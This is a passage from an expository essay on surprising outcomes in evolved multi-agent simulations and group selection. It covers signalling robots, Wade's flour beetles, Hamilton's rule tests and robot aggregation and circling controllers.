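The researchers did not test this explanation, and it may be incomplete. A sender could keep its timing and also vary its signal strength, which would do no harm as long as receivers ignored the strength. Bernard and colleagues accept that a second method could evolve alongside the first if the two did not interfere. There may also have been too little left to gain. Even a crude use of signal strength is a large improvement for a population stuck at 0.2, but it may add almost nothing for a pair that already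 scores 0.47.

A fitness valley is easy to calculate in a game where two agents must make the same choice. *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium* (2020) uses simulated robots that hunt in pairs. If both attack the same boar, each gets 125 points, and if both attack the same stag, each gets 250. A robot that attacks alone gets nothing. Suppose a share *q* of the population always attacks stags, the rest always attack boars, and the program pairs robots at random. A stag hunter then averages 250*q* points and a boar hunter 125(1 − *q*), so stag hunters score higher only when *q* exceeds 1/3. A lone stag-hunting mutant among boar hunters gets nothing. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2016) points out that this kind of cooperation is stable once a population has it, but difficult to reach.

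The simulated robots escaped, however, because they evolved a way to coordinate with their partners. If a partner reliably joins whichever hunt a robot starts, a robot that switches to stags gains immediately, so there is no fitness valley to cross. A designer who analyses the game with fixed strategies may therefore predict a trap that agents can avoid by responding to each other. Conversely, game theory predicts that reciprocity, or returning help to those who give it, should be widespread, but it did not evolve in the simulated robots in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (André and Nolfi, 2016). André and Nolfi found that reciprocity can evolve if it takes very few mutations, but not if it takes many.

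### Identical experiments, different outcomes

In the signalling experiment, one route was so much easier that every population took it. When two routes are about equally easy, different populations can take different routes by chance.

Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, evolved 20 populations of foraging robots under identical conditions. Groups of 20 cloned robots searched a three-metre arena for food that they could detect only when on top of it. Each robot could shine a blue or a green light. The robots in every population evolved to shine one colour while at the food, but in nine populations they also shone the other colour while away from it.

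These nine populations began to diverge from the other 11 within ten generations. In the 11, the light at the food became common first, and the second colour soon disappeared. In the nine, the second colour spread at least as fast as the light at the food, and the robots came to depend on the second colour. When Wischmann and colleagues switched it off away from the food, scores fell in these nine populations in every generation after the first, but never changed significantly in the other 11.

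After 1,000 generations, the populations with one signal averaged 0.196 and those with two averaged 0.168. The populations with two signals had come to depend on the second, although they would probably have done better if they had never evolved it.

Yet the two-signal robots did better when the researchers put ten robots from one population in an arena with ten from another, a test that had played no part in their evolution. The one-signal populations now averaged only 0.111, while the two-signal populations averaged 0.14. Which strategy is better therefore depends on whether the robots will have to compete with other populations, and a designer who discarded the nine lower-scoring populations would have lost the more robust robots.

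### A traffic rule before there was traffic

The order in which behaviours evolve can also be surprising when every population ends with the same solution. Many ants lay a chemical (pheromone) trail on their way home from food, which other ants follow. A busy trail also needs a rule for what ants do when they collide. In *Regulatory mechanism predates the evolution of self-organizing capacity in simulated ant-like robots* (Fujisawa, Ichinose and Dobata, 2019), the collision rule evolved before the trail. One would expect the opposite order, because a traffic rule is useless without a trail, and the paper describes this as the assumption that initially seemed reasonable.

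Swarms of 30 simulated robots foraged in a corridor nine metres long and 90 centimetres wide, with food at one end and the nest at the other. Robots carrying food always left a scent. Each genome had four genes with two settings each. One gene controlled whether a robot could detect the scent. The other three controlled whether it backed away or stood still after a collision, with one gene each for searching, carrying food and following a trail. The robots in a swarm shared one genome, and swarms that made more trips with food left more copies of it.

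All 50 runs ended with the best combination, in which robots detect the scent and, after a collision, those carrying food stand still while all others back away. The populations quickly evolved to back away while searching, which helped with or without a trail. They then needed two more changes, scent detection and a rule to back away while following a trail. In 44 runs, the winning swarms' ancestors acquired the rule first. In five, scent detection came first, and one run took a longer route.

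Scent detection on its own made the swarms worse at foraging, because robots crowded onto the trail and blocked each other. The collision rule on its own was *neutral* (it had no effect on fitness), because a robot that cannot detect a trail never follows one. Selection neither favoured nor removed the rule, so it could become more common by chance.

The full solution is likely to arise sooner when the neutral collision rule appears before scent detection. There were 200 swarms, and each gene had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mutating per generation. If 20% of the swarms happen to carry the neutral rule, these 40 swarms will produce the scent mutation about once every 25 generations. In the five runs where scent detection came first, only 1% to 2% of swarms had it, because selection kept removing those swarms. The two to four that had it at any time would produce the missing collision rule about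 once every 250 to 500 generations. The neutral rule never took over the population on its own, but it only had to be present in some swarms when the scent mutation arrived.

Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew the best set of behaviours when they chose the genes. They also gave collisions on the trail a separate gene, so the rule had no effect on fitness until there was a trail to follow. In a neural network, a mutation that changed this reaction might well change others too. The researchers expect a similar order if robots that back away while searching automatically do so on trails, since the rule would already be in place. The figure of 44 in 50 applies only to this genome, and other designs could give a different balance.

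### Finding the turning point in a run

A designer who watched only the scores would not have noticed the collision rule spreading. *Replay experiments* can detect such hidden steps. The experimenter saves the population at various generations, restarts evolution many times from each saved population with new random numbers, and counts how many restarts reach the outcome of interest. If the count is much higher from generation 60 than from generation 50, the population changed between those generations in a way that made the outcome more likely.

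In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) applied this method to evolved programs that had to classify a number as small, large or neither. The programs did not interact, so the study was a test of the method rather than of group behaviour. In 529 of 1,000 runs, the best program got stuck passing exactly 75% of the test cases, and only three runs solved the problem. They restarted each of those three runs 100 times from every generation before its solution, for a total of about 36,700 further runs.

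In the first population, the chance of eventual success jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, while the best score stayed at 75%. In the second, the chance rose from 5% to 62% as the best score rose by one percentage point. In the third, the chance sometimes fell substantially as the population evolved. Replays show when the chance changed, but not why. The first population's main line of descent had no mutation in the critical generation, so the cause may have been elsewhere in the population.

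Even a harmful mutation can make a solution more likely to evolve later. Ferguson and Lalejini cite an earlier experiment in which one such mutation raised the chance that digital organisms would evolve associative learning by 64 percentage points. The mutation that produced the learning came 26 steps later.

When agents interact, the experimenter should save the whole population rather than only its best member. The method also needs at least one run that reached the outcome, so it could not have shown how close Bernard and colleagues' free-moving populations ever came to using signal strength.

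### Closing the easy route

Their experiment suggests that if a population keeps settling on a mediocre solution, removing that solution may let a better one evolve. But the designer has to identify the easy solution first and then wait. The average score of the populations with fixed senders stayed at 0.2 for almost 800 generations. A designer who stopped after 500 would probably have concluded that blocking the timing had simply prevented communication.

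A larger population may not help. If twice as many agents produce twice as many mutations, both discoveries come twice as fast and the odds remain 42 to 1. So the steadier outcomes in larger simulated worlds may not be better, because a large population might only reach the easy solution more reliably. Slowing the spread of each new behaviour might help more, as it slightly helped the rare biomorph, but it would also slow the spread of improvements.

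Repeating a run shows which outcomes are common. With odds of 11 to 9, as in the experiment with blue and green lights, three runs would all come out the same way about a quarter of the time, and the designer might think that only one strategy was possible. Ten runs would all agree less than 1% of the time. But Bernard and colleagues had 40 runs that agreed, and they only discovered that a better method was within reach when they changed how the senders could move.

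## Why designers expect the wrong outcome

Bernard and colleagues knew every rule of their signalling experiment, yet none of their 40 populations communicated in the way they expected. In the 1960s, biologists made a similar mistake about wild animals. The dispute that followed led to a laboratory experiment on flour beetles, and later to a well-known argument about why people wrongly predict the results of selection.

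### Animals that were supposed to hold back

Most animals can breed fast enough to exhaust their food supply, yet most populations don't appear to do so. In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. In his account, displays let animals gauge their numbers, and territories keep some of them from mating. He argued that groups without such habits eat all their food and die out, leaving the groups whose members limit their breeding.

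Sinervo (1997) sets out the main objection in *Levels of Selection*, one that George Williams and others soon raised. A mutant that ignores the limit leaves more offspring than its neighbours, so its genes spread through the group. Suppose a fox has one cub fewer than it could, and the rabbits it spares support two extra cubs among 20 foxes. Each fox gains a tenth of a cub on average, so the restrained fox is 0.9 of a cub worse off and the other 19 are slightly better off.

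In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky (2007) accepts that restraint could evolve through competition between groups, but only under narrow conditions. In a simulation that Yudkowsky cites, altruists give up 3% of their fitness, and all-altruist groups are twice as fit as all-selfish ones. Altruists and selfish individuals coexist when each group has 25 members and migrants from other groups replace 20% of those that die. The altruists disappear if the groups have 50 members or if altruists give up 6% of their fitness.

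### What happened to the beetles

Michael Wade created strong competition between groups of red flour beetles (*Tribolium castaneum*) in the laboratory. Every 37 days, he selected whole populations by their number of adults and used them to found the next set (Wade, 1976, *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*). He selected for large populations in one series and small ones in another. In a control series, he did not select between populations, so only selection among the individuals inside each one could change its size.

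The selected populations responded within three or four generations, and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. The controls changed too, falling from an average of over 200 adults to about 50 in nine intervals of 37 days. Wade tested the beetles and found that fecundity (how many eggs they laid), development time, body weight and the rate of cannibalism all contributed to the differences between the series.

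The popular version of the experiment is simpler. According to Yudkowsky, Wade repeatedly selected for low numbers of adults, and "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than restrain their breeding. A reader commented under the essay that this account was not completely accurate, and the differences do affect the argument.

Cannibalism was only one of the four traits, and Wade doesn't single out female larvae in his summary of the results. Fecundity, another of the four, fits poorly with the popular version. If beetles in the small populations laid fewer eggs, then some of the reduction came from actual restraint in breeding, alongside the cannibalism.

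The popular version also leaves out the control populations, which lost about three-quarters of their adults without any selection for small populations. Competition among individuals was already shrinking the populations, so a designer can't attribute every small population, or all the cannibalism in it, to group selection.

These beetles were also already cannibals, so selection could increase an existing habit. *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* notes that adult flour beetles eat eggs, and Lloyd published a paper on how they regulate their adult numbers by cannibalism in 1968, eight years before Wade's paper.

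An invented example shows why cannibalism is the easier route to a small population. Suppose 20 beetles, each able to reproduce alone, produce ten offspring apiece that reach adulthood, for a total of 200. One mutant produces only five. Another produces ten but eats five of its neighbours' eggs.

| Mutant | Adults in the population | Mutant's own offspring | Mutant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 | 5.0% |
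| Lays fewer eggs | 195 | 5 | 2.6% |
| Eats others' eggs | 195 | 10 | 5.1% |

An experimenter who counts adults can't tell the two mutants apart and would favour both populations equally. Within the population, though, the restrained mutant's share halves, while the cannibal's rises slightly even before counting the food value of the eggs. Selection between groups therefore has to overcome selection within groups for the restrained mutant to spread, whereas both favour the cannibal.

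Wade rewarded a low count of adults on a particular day, regardless of what the beetles had eaten. Wynne-Edwards's idea was that groups survive by not exhausting their food, so the experiment does not test it directly. The two criteria overlap, but a designer would treat them as different fitness functions.

### The order in which people search

Yudkowsky argues that the biologists made this mistake because they found restraint beautiful. They began with a picture of nature in balance, then looked for a process that would produce it. They found one in competition between groups, but didn't ask what else it might produce.

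*Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008) names this habit and explains how it works. A person solving a problem thinks of only a few solutions that already rank high by their own preferences, because there are far too many possible solutions to list and score. If a tribe expects food to run short, someone may suggest that each couple have only one child, but nobody suggests that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat each other's daughters.

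This way of searching works well when people choose the solution themselves, but it fails when they are predicting a process that ranks solutions differently. Their first idea is then the one they would have chosen, and they may think it is likely because it came to mind first. The arguments they later find for it can be elaborate and sincere, but they support a conclusion that had nothing to do with how selection works.

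The mechanism is plausible, but a single historical episode is thin evidence for it. The biologists had reasons other than aesthetic ones for thinking of restraint. Many species do have fewer young than they physically could, as several people pointed out in the comments under the 2007 essay. Selection among individuals can produce this. If a bird can lay eight small eggs, each with a 20% chance of surviving, or four large ones, each with a 50% chance, the four large eggs yield 2.0 survivors on average and the eight small ones 1.6. Yudkowsky added a note accepting such cases and explaining that they involve no sacrifice for the group. But they do mean that Wynne-Edwards picked the wrong explanation for a real phenomenon.

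A commenter on the later essay objected that humans facing shortages *have* found the ugly solution, by enslaving their neighbours and preventing them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that the solution would not occur to the reader and had not occurred to the biologists, not that no human could think of it. This makes the theory easier to defend but less useful for prediction. If different people find different solutions natural, we can infer little about the direction of an error from the fact that a human made the prediction, unless we also know that person's preferences.

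Another commenter suspected hindsight. Yudkowsky calls the beetles' cannibalism "massively obvious in retrospect" and holds that biologists who had searched neutrally would have thought of it long before restraint. Perhaps they would have, but nobody tested this in 1970. A controlled test would ask people who don't know what Wade found to predict the result of selecting for small populations, and to say which outcome they would prefer.

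### What defenders of group selection add

Commenters disagree most sharply about what the beetles prove. In *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, one commenter argues that the beetles support group selection because their populations did become small, and that how this happened doesn't matter. Another replies that Yudkowsky was attacking the biased prediction rather than group selection itself.

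Selection between groups works in the laboratory. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists 12 sets of laboratory studies, on beetles, plants, rats, chickens and microbes, and reports that all of them found a significant response. The responses were larger than classical models would suggest, although Goodnight admits that it is hard to say exactly what response to expect. A list of published successes may leave out failures, but this one is long enough to show that the effect is real.

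The theorists who had done the mathematics also predicted the wrong outcome. Goodnight gives two likely reasons, both from a review by Wade. Early models mixed the members of the successful groups before forming new ones, which erases most of the differences between groups in each generation, while Wade's method kept groups together. The models also gave each gene a fixed effect that added to the others, but the size of a beetle population depends on how its members affect one another.

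Goodnight tested the second reason by selecting whole communities of two beetle species for population size. The differences between the selected lines vanished when Goodnight separated the species, and they did not return when each species got a new partner that had not been through the selection. The response depended on those two particular partners being together, so measuring either species alone would not have revealed it.

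Yudkowsky recommends calculating instead of arguing from what seems attractive. That is good advice, but the result is only as good as the model. One commenter on his 2007 essay started programming a simulation of fast-breeding and slow-breeding foxes to settle an argument, then gave up because too many of the numbers would have been guesses.

Selection between groups can also produce outcomes that people like. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, describes how William Muir bred hens by selecting every hen from the most productive cages. Egg production rose by 160% in six generations, and Wilson says the method favoured peaceful, cooperative birds. Brandvain and Wade, in *The evolution of competition and policing* (2007), argue that selection among groups can favour individuals that police others to their own disadvantage,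 or groups whose members limit how hard they compete. A designer who always predicted the worst outcome would therefore be wrong about the hens, and possibly about other cases.

The remaining disagreement is about group selection in nature. Yudkowsky accepts that anyone can create group selection in a laboratory, but doubts that it is often strong enough in the wild to build complex adaptations that harm individuals' own fitness. A comment in *group selection update* describes the debate in much the same way. The disagreement matters less for artificial evolution, because the designer decides how strongly to select between groups.

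Yudkowsky also remarks that natural selection has "no obvious search order here", since restraint and cannibalism seem about equally simple as mutations. The biomorphs and the signalling agents give reason to doubt this, because some behaviours arise far more often than others. Cannibalism only requires beetles that already eat eggs to eat more of them. Evolution does have a search order, which depends on the existing genomes and how mutation changes them, not on a person's preferences.

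Yudkowsky's most practical point is also his strongest. How easily a solution comes to mind is no evidence that selection will find it, and anyone who predicts that it will has to explain how the responsible genes would become more common. His diagnosis of wishful thinking is much less convincing. It doesn't fit Bernard and colleagues very well, since nobody finds signal strength morally or aesthetically better than timing. They had provided a channel for messages and expected the agents to use it as an engineer would, which is anthropomorphic but not especially optimistic.

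### Confusing the group with its members

Education research suggests another source of such errors, one that doesn't depend on preferences. *Thinking in Levels* (Wilensky and Resnick, 1999) describes case studies of people trying to understand systems with many interacting parts. Some were high-school students who wrote simulations in StarLogo, a programming language in which the user gives simple rules to many "turtles" and watches what they do together.

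Two of the students, Ari and Fadhil, simulated cars on a road. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead, and otherwise sped up until it reached the speed limit. Cars bunched up behind a radar trap, as the students had expected. They then removed the trap and expected the traffic to flow smoothly, but it still jammed. They suspected the cars' different starting speeds, yet jams formed even when every car started at the same speed. The cars started at random distances from one another, so some were too close to the car ahead and had to brake, which made the cars behind them brake too.

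The jams also moved backwards, although every car moved forwards. Cars left the front of a jam while others joined the back, so the cars in it kept changing. Resnick tells of two visiting computer scientists who already knew that jams move backwards. One suggested that this explained the number of accidents on Los Angeles freeways, because cars were rushing forwards into jams coming the other way. The other thought about it and pointed out that cars crash into other cars, not into jams.

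Wilensky and Resnick call the computer scientist's mistake a confusion of *levels*, which means attributing a group's properties to its members, or the reverse. They call the students' assumption part of a *deterministic-centralized mindset*, the tendency to assume that a pattern needs a leader or a specific cause, such as a radar trap.

Trained scientists have made the same assumption about slime moulds, whose cells live separately while food is plentiful and gather into clusters when it runs short. Biologists long believed that special "founder" cells coordinated the gathering. In 1970, Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel published a mathematical model in which the cells gather without any founder. Every cell in the model follows the same rule, releasing a chemical and moving towards higher concentrations of it.

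Wilensky and Resnick chose this handful of cases because they were instructive. The cases show that intelligent people, including those who wrote the rules themselves, make these mistakes, but not how often or whether these mistakes are more common than other kinds. There was also no comparison group.

Still, confusion of levels explains the expectation of restrained breeding more simply. Someone who assumes that a population stays small because its individuals hold back will predict restraint, even without finding it beautiful. But a population can stay small while every member breeds as fast as it can, provided that enough of the young get eaten.

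A breeder who selects individuals can make the same mistake. *Experimental studies of group selection* reports that selecting individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves, and that selecting individual beetles for a high rate of emigration produced lines that emigrated less. The selected traits depended on interactions among individuals. For example, a plant might have the largest leaves in its dish because it takes resources from its neighbours. If its offspring filled a dish, they would all take resources from one another.

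An experiment could separate wishful thinking from confusion of levels by asking people to predict what would happen if a breeder selected the cages with the most injuries. Wishful thinkers should hope for a harmless explanation, such as clumsier birds. People who confuse levels should expect every hen to become aggressive, although one very aggressive hen per cage might be enough to cause the injuries.

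### Behaviour that only a simulation can reveal

Some predictions fail even when the person making them has no bias and keeps the levels apart. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) defines a kind of large-scale behaviour that causes such failures. A state of the whole system is *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. External conditions include the starting state and any random events from outside the system, so in artificial evolution they would include the first genomes and the random numbers that determine the mutations.

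The Game of Life, a grid of living and empty cells, has examples of both kinds. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and an empty cell comes alive if exactly three are.

A "glider" is a pattern of five living cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who has checked those four steps can work out that after four million steps on an otherwise empty grid, the glider will be a million cells further along. Its position isn't weakly emergent, because it can be predicted without simulating every step.

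The R-pentomino also starts with five living cells, but it grows into a large, irregular spread of debris, throwing off gliders as it grows. It settles down after 1,103 steps. Nobody has a formula that gives this number from the starting pattern, and people found it by running the steps.

Bedau's definition of weak emergence doesn't require surprise, unlike the emergence test of Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère. Someone who has watched the R-pentomino a hundred times will know exactly what it does, but its behaviour is still weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it. The definition doesn't require anything mysterious either, since the rules fully determine the outcome.

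Showing that a behaviour can be predicted only by simulation is difficult in practice. Failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. A glider's path, for example, seems to require simulation until one notices that the pattern repeats. For most evolved systems, calling a behaviour weakly emergent is therefore a conjecture.

The definition also concerns deriving a particular state, while designers often need only a less exact prediction. Bedau allows that people can discover regularities in weakly emergent behaviour by running many simulations and seeing what usually happens. A designer may not know which robot will reach the food first in a given trial, but still be confident that unrelated robots will crowd round it.

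### What a typical surprise illustrates

Many of the surprises in evolved populations can be explained from the rules in a few lines, without a simulation. This is true of the falling creatures, the swarms with a fixed opinion and the box-surfing seekers, so their behaviour is not weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense.

Even careful designers can fail to predict a behaviour, because they have to pick it out from all the behaviours that the rules allow. Explaining it after the run is easier because they only have to check one. The designers of the hide-and-seek game could easily have confirmed that box surfing was possible if someone had suggested it, but nobody did. They could have predicted it in principle, but it was one of an enormous number of equally simple ideas they would have had to consider.

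Other outcomes look more like Bedau's limit. When nine of 20 identical populations evolved a second signal light and 11 did not, a designer could have listed both possibilities in advance, but would have had to follow the random mutations through each run to predict which populations would evolve the light. The order in which predator and prey robots went through their strategies in a particular run is probably similar.

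In most reported surprises, the designer seems to have overlooked a possibility rather than faced a calculation that nobody could have done. We can't tell from these reports which cause is more common overall, because a surprise that can be explained in one sentence makes a better anecdote than one that nobody can explain.

In Wade's beetle experiment, anyone who knew that adult beetles eat eggs could have predicted that selecting for small populations might favour cannibalism. Without breeding the beetles, it was much harder to predict what size the populations would settle at, and how much of the change would come from eating eggs rather than laying fewer.

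## How to predict the outcome before a run

Some predictions about evolved populations have come true, including one based on Hamilton's rule. Under this rule, selection favours helping when *r* × *b* > *c*, so anyone who knows the relatedness (*r*), the benefit (*b*) and the cost (*c*) can predict whether altruism will spread. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule with the same small robots as in the token experiment, and the prediction held at 25 different settings.

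### Predicting one number

Groups of eight simulated robots pushed eight food items towards a white wall. Each robot's network had 33 connection weights and three outputs. Two outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared an item it delivered. A robot that kept the item earned *c* points. A robot that shared it earned nothing, and its seven groupmates split *b* points equally. The experimenters set *c* and *b*, so they controlled how much a robot lost by sharing and how much its groupmates gained.

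They set relatedness by mixing clones and unrelated individuals, using the same five values from 0 to 1 as Mitri and colleagues' signalling experiment. Groups with three genomes in a ratio of 3:3:2 had a relatedness of about 0.25, and those with a ratio of 6:1:1 had about 0.54.

Suppose a robot gets 1 point for keeping an item, while sharing it gives the robot's seven groupmates 4 points, split equally. In a 3:3:2 group, a robot has on average 1.75 clones among its groupmates. Sharing therefore gives its clones an average total of 1.75 × 4/7 = 1 point, the same as the robot would get by keeping the item, so selection should favour neither choice. In a 6:1:1 group, a robot has on average 3.75 clones, which together get about 2.1 points when it shares, so sharing should spread.

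Waibel and colleagues combined five relatedness values with five cost-to-benefit ratios. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. The lowest ratio was 0.01, and the other four matched the positive relatedness values, so four combinations fell on the boundary, where *r* = *c*/*b*. The genomes started random, so robots initially shared about half their food. The last column of the table gives the variance between populations as a fraction of the largest variance possible for that average.

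| Combination | Prediction | Share of food shared at the end | Variation between populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* greater than *c*/*b* | Sharing takes over | Slightly below 1 | 0.018 |
| *r* equal to *c*/*b* | Chance decides | Close to the initial 0.5 | 0.204 |
| *r* less than *c*/*b* | Sharing disappears | Slightly above 0 | 0.015 |

The switch to altruism came where the rule predicted at every cost-to-benefit ratio. The results on the boundary test the rule equally well. If selection favours neither choice there, the average level of sharing should stay near one half while individual populations drift away from it in both directions. The populations did drift this way, typically by about 23 percentage points. New mutations kept sharing from ever quite reaching 0 or 1.

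The rule still worked even though the robots broke several assumptions that biologists usually make when they derive it, such as that each mutation has only a small effect. A single moderate mutation changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter in over 40% of cases, and its effect depended on a second gene in nearly 60% of cases.

One reason is that the rule had to predict only one quantity, the share of delivered food that robots gave away. Vast numbers of different networks produce the same share, and the rule doesn't predict which of them will evolve, how the robots will search, what route they will take to the wall or how much food they will deliver. The experimenters also made sure that sharing an item lowered the giver's fitness and raised the other robots' fitness by fixed amounts, whatever the other robots did. In the earlier experiment, the value of pushing a large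 token depended on how many teammates were also trying, so *r* alone was not enough to predict the switching point.

*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the token experiment and then says that the result quantitatively confirms Hamilton's rule. But the quantitative evidence comes from the 2011 experiment, since the earlier one compared only clones with strangers.

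Field biologists rarely know the exact costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, note that the rule has had relatively few empirical tests. They needed data from a long-term study to show that helping to raise others' young reduced a bird's survival. A designer of artificial agents can apply the rule more easily, because the program already contains the payoffs. But the rule can predict only whether a costly kind of help will spread, so it couldn't have predicted that seekers would ride on boxes.

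### Four numbers and one bit

Where no theory covers the case, a designer can try every possible controller, provided the controller is small enough. Gauci, Chen and colleagues did this in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (2014) for robots that had to gather in one place. The robots had no memory and could not communicate. Each had a single one-bit sensor that detected whether another robot was straight ahead.

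A robot like this can do only two things, one for each sensor reading, so four numbers specify its whole controller: the speeds of the left and right wheels when it sees nothing, and their speeds when it sees a robot. Each number runs from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards). Gauci and colleagues tried 21 settings for each number, or 21⁴ = 194,481 controllers, and tested each controller in 100 simulations with ten robots. The best was (−0.7, −1, 1, −1).

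With these numbers, a robot that sees nothing reverses round a circle. If the wheels are a distance *w* apart and turn at speeds *v*ₗ and *v*ᵣ, the radius of the circle is

R = (w/2) × (vᵣ + vₗ) / (vᵣ − vₗ)

The wheels were 5.1 cm apart, so R = 2.55 × (−1.7)/(−0.3) = 14.45 cm. A robot that sees another spins on the spot, because its wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions.

Few people would guess that this makes robots gather, since no robot ever drives towards another. It works because a robot spins until it loses sight of the other one and then starts a new circle, whose centre is slightly closer to the other robot. Let *d* be the distance from the centre of the circle to a stationary robot of radius *ρ*. Gauci and colleagues showed that after each sighting the new distance *d*′ satisfies

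d′² = d² − 4Rρ

The robots had a radius of 3.7 cm, so *d*² falls by about 214 with each sighting. The robots can touch once *d* reaches 21.85 cm, the circle's radius plus the radii of the two robots. From a starting distance of 50 cm, this takes (2,500 − 477)/214 ≈ 9.5 sightings, so ten are enough. One lap of the circle takes about 8.4 seconds, so the robots should meet within 84 seconds.

In the grid search, controllers that made each robot drive straight at any robot it saw did worse than the best controllers, although a designer writing the controller by hand would probably have chosen that behaviour. Gauci and colleagues call the result somewhat counter-intuitive.

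Tests with ten robots also predicted what much larger swarms would do. The experimenters ran 100 simulations at each of ten swarm sizes, from 100 to 1,000 robots, and every swarm formed a single cluster. In 27 of 30 trials with 40 real robots, all of them gathered within 15 minutes. Two trials each left one robot out, and the other ended with clusters of 25 and 15, which merged when the robots ran for about three more minutes.

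### A proof with a gap

Gauci and colleagues also published a proof that two moving robots with this controller always meet. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, found that the proof relied on a hidden assumption that two robots would meet if their circles were close enough together. Such robots can instead follow each other round the same circle forever without either seeing the other. The controller failed in 4.24% of 10,000 simulations from random starting positions.

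Steinberg and Solovey replaced it with one that provably always works for two robots, although the same obvious idea did badly with ten. Each robot spins on the spot until it sees the other, then drives straight ahead. If only one sees the other, it drives forward while the other spins, until it arrives or the other sees it too. Once both see each other, they drive until they meet.

With more robots, no controller of this kind is guaranteed to make them gather. *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (Daymude, Harasha and colleagues, 2021) showed that the 2014 controller can get stuck whenever there are more than three robots. If they start in pairs, back to back and facing away from everyone else, each robot tries to reverse and its partner blocks it. Steinberg and Solovey then sorted all four-number controllers into 36 types and found, for each type, a number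 of robots and a starting arrangement from which they never gather.

Yet the real robots gathered in nearly every trial. Daymude and colleagues point out that real robots slip and jostle one another, which frees them from these deadlocks. In their simulations, swarms still gathered when the sensors were wrong up to 5% of the time, but much more noise stopped many of them from gathering within the time limit. It is therefore false that these robots always gather, but there is good evidence that they nearly always do from scattered starts. A designer has to decide which claim matters before choosing between a proof and a set of trials.

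### Maps of conditions

Robots with the same kind of sensor can produce other group behaviours if they respond to it differently. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2026) studies one rule that can make robots circle and another that can make them disperse. The sensor still gives one bit, but now covers a cone in front of the robot.

| Group behaviour | Robot in view | No robot in view | What counts as success |
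|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | Drive forwards, turning one way | Drive forwards, turning the other way | The farthest robot is less than 1% farther from the centre than the nearest, and all keep moving at the set speed |
| Dispersal | Reverse in a straight line | Spin on the spot | The distances between nearest neighbours have a variance below 0.005 |

Vega and colleagues kept each rule fixed and varied the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the range and width of their view. They simulated each combination ten times and coloured it on a chart by how many of the runs succeeded. Chemists use similar charts to show the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam.

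The circling rule also produced ellipses, clumps and groups that broke apart. Circling appeared only in a narrow band on the chart of the number of robots against the width of view. Dispersal was less sensitive to these settings, and speed and turning rate did not affect it.

In an earlier paper, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Swarm Control*, used geometry to explain why the number of robots and the width of view are linked. Place *N* robots at equal distances round a circle of radius *R*, each facing along the circle. The next robot then lies at an angle of π/*N* from straight ahead, at a distance of 2*R* sin(π/*N*). Now suppose that it sits exactly at the far corner of the cone, which has width φ and range γ. Half the width must then equal the angle, and the range must equal the distance:

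φ = 2π/N and R = γ / (2 sin(π/N))

Each robot is on the border between seeing its neighbour and not seeing it, so it keeps switching between its two turns and follows the circle on average. It must also be able to turn tightly enough. A robot with speed *v* and turning rate ω (in radians per second) drives round a circle of radius *v*/ω, which gives the last condition:

v/ω ≤ γ / (2 sin(π/N))

Six robots with a range of one metre therefore need a 60° view, and their circle will have a radius of one metre. A robot that moves at 0.25 metres a second and turns at 45° (0.785 radians) a second has a turning radius of 0.32 metres, which is small enough to follow that circle.

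The proof says that robots already in a perfect circle can stay in it, but not that they will form one. In simulations with other starting positions, they often did, though near the limit on turning some groups eventually fell apart. Nor are these the only conditions that work. For a view of just 12°, the formula requires 30 robots, whereas the simulated chart predicted well-shaped circles from nine upwards. Vega and colleagues tried this with four to 11 real robots and found that nine were indeed needed. They also predicted that the circle would become too large to hold together at 31 robots, but had only 11 to test. (In this paper, the farthest robot could be up to 30% farther from the centre than the nearest. The stricter limit of 1% in the later paper would make the circling region smaller.)

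Predictions from the later charts were only partly right. Eight real robots dispersed in every trial, and six formed a stable circle. The chart predicted a stable circle for seven as well, but theirs gradually broke up. The geometric formula would not have predicted this failure, because the robots' 50° view was closer to the 51° it gives for seven robots than to the 60° it gives for six. Vega and colleagues conclude that their simulator needs to capture more of the real robots' imperfections.

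Ten runs per point is also a small sample. A behaviour that appears in only 74% of runs will still appear in all ten about one time in 20, and a chart has many points, so some may be solid by chance. A large block of solid colour is much better evidence than a single solid square, because chance is unlikely to produce many solid squares side by side. A designer choosing settings for real robots should pick a point well inside the block.

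### When there are too many controllers to try

Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as controllers gain parameters. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) gives robots a second one-bit sensor, so each controller needs eight wheel speeds, two for each of the four possible readings, plus a number for the sensor's angle. With 21 settings for each speed, there would be about 38 billion controllers even before varying the angle. The cylinder-carrying robots have 184 weights, far too many to search exhaustively.

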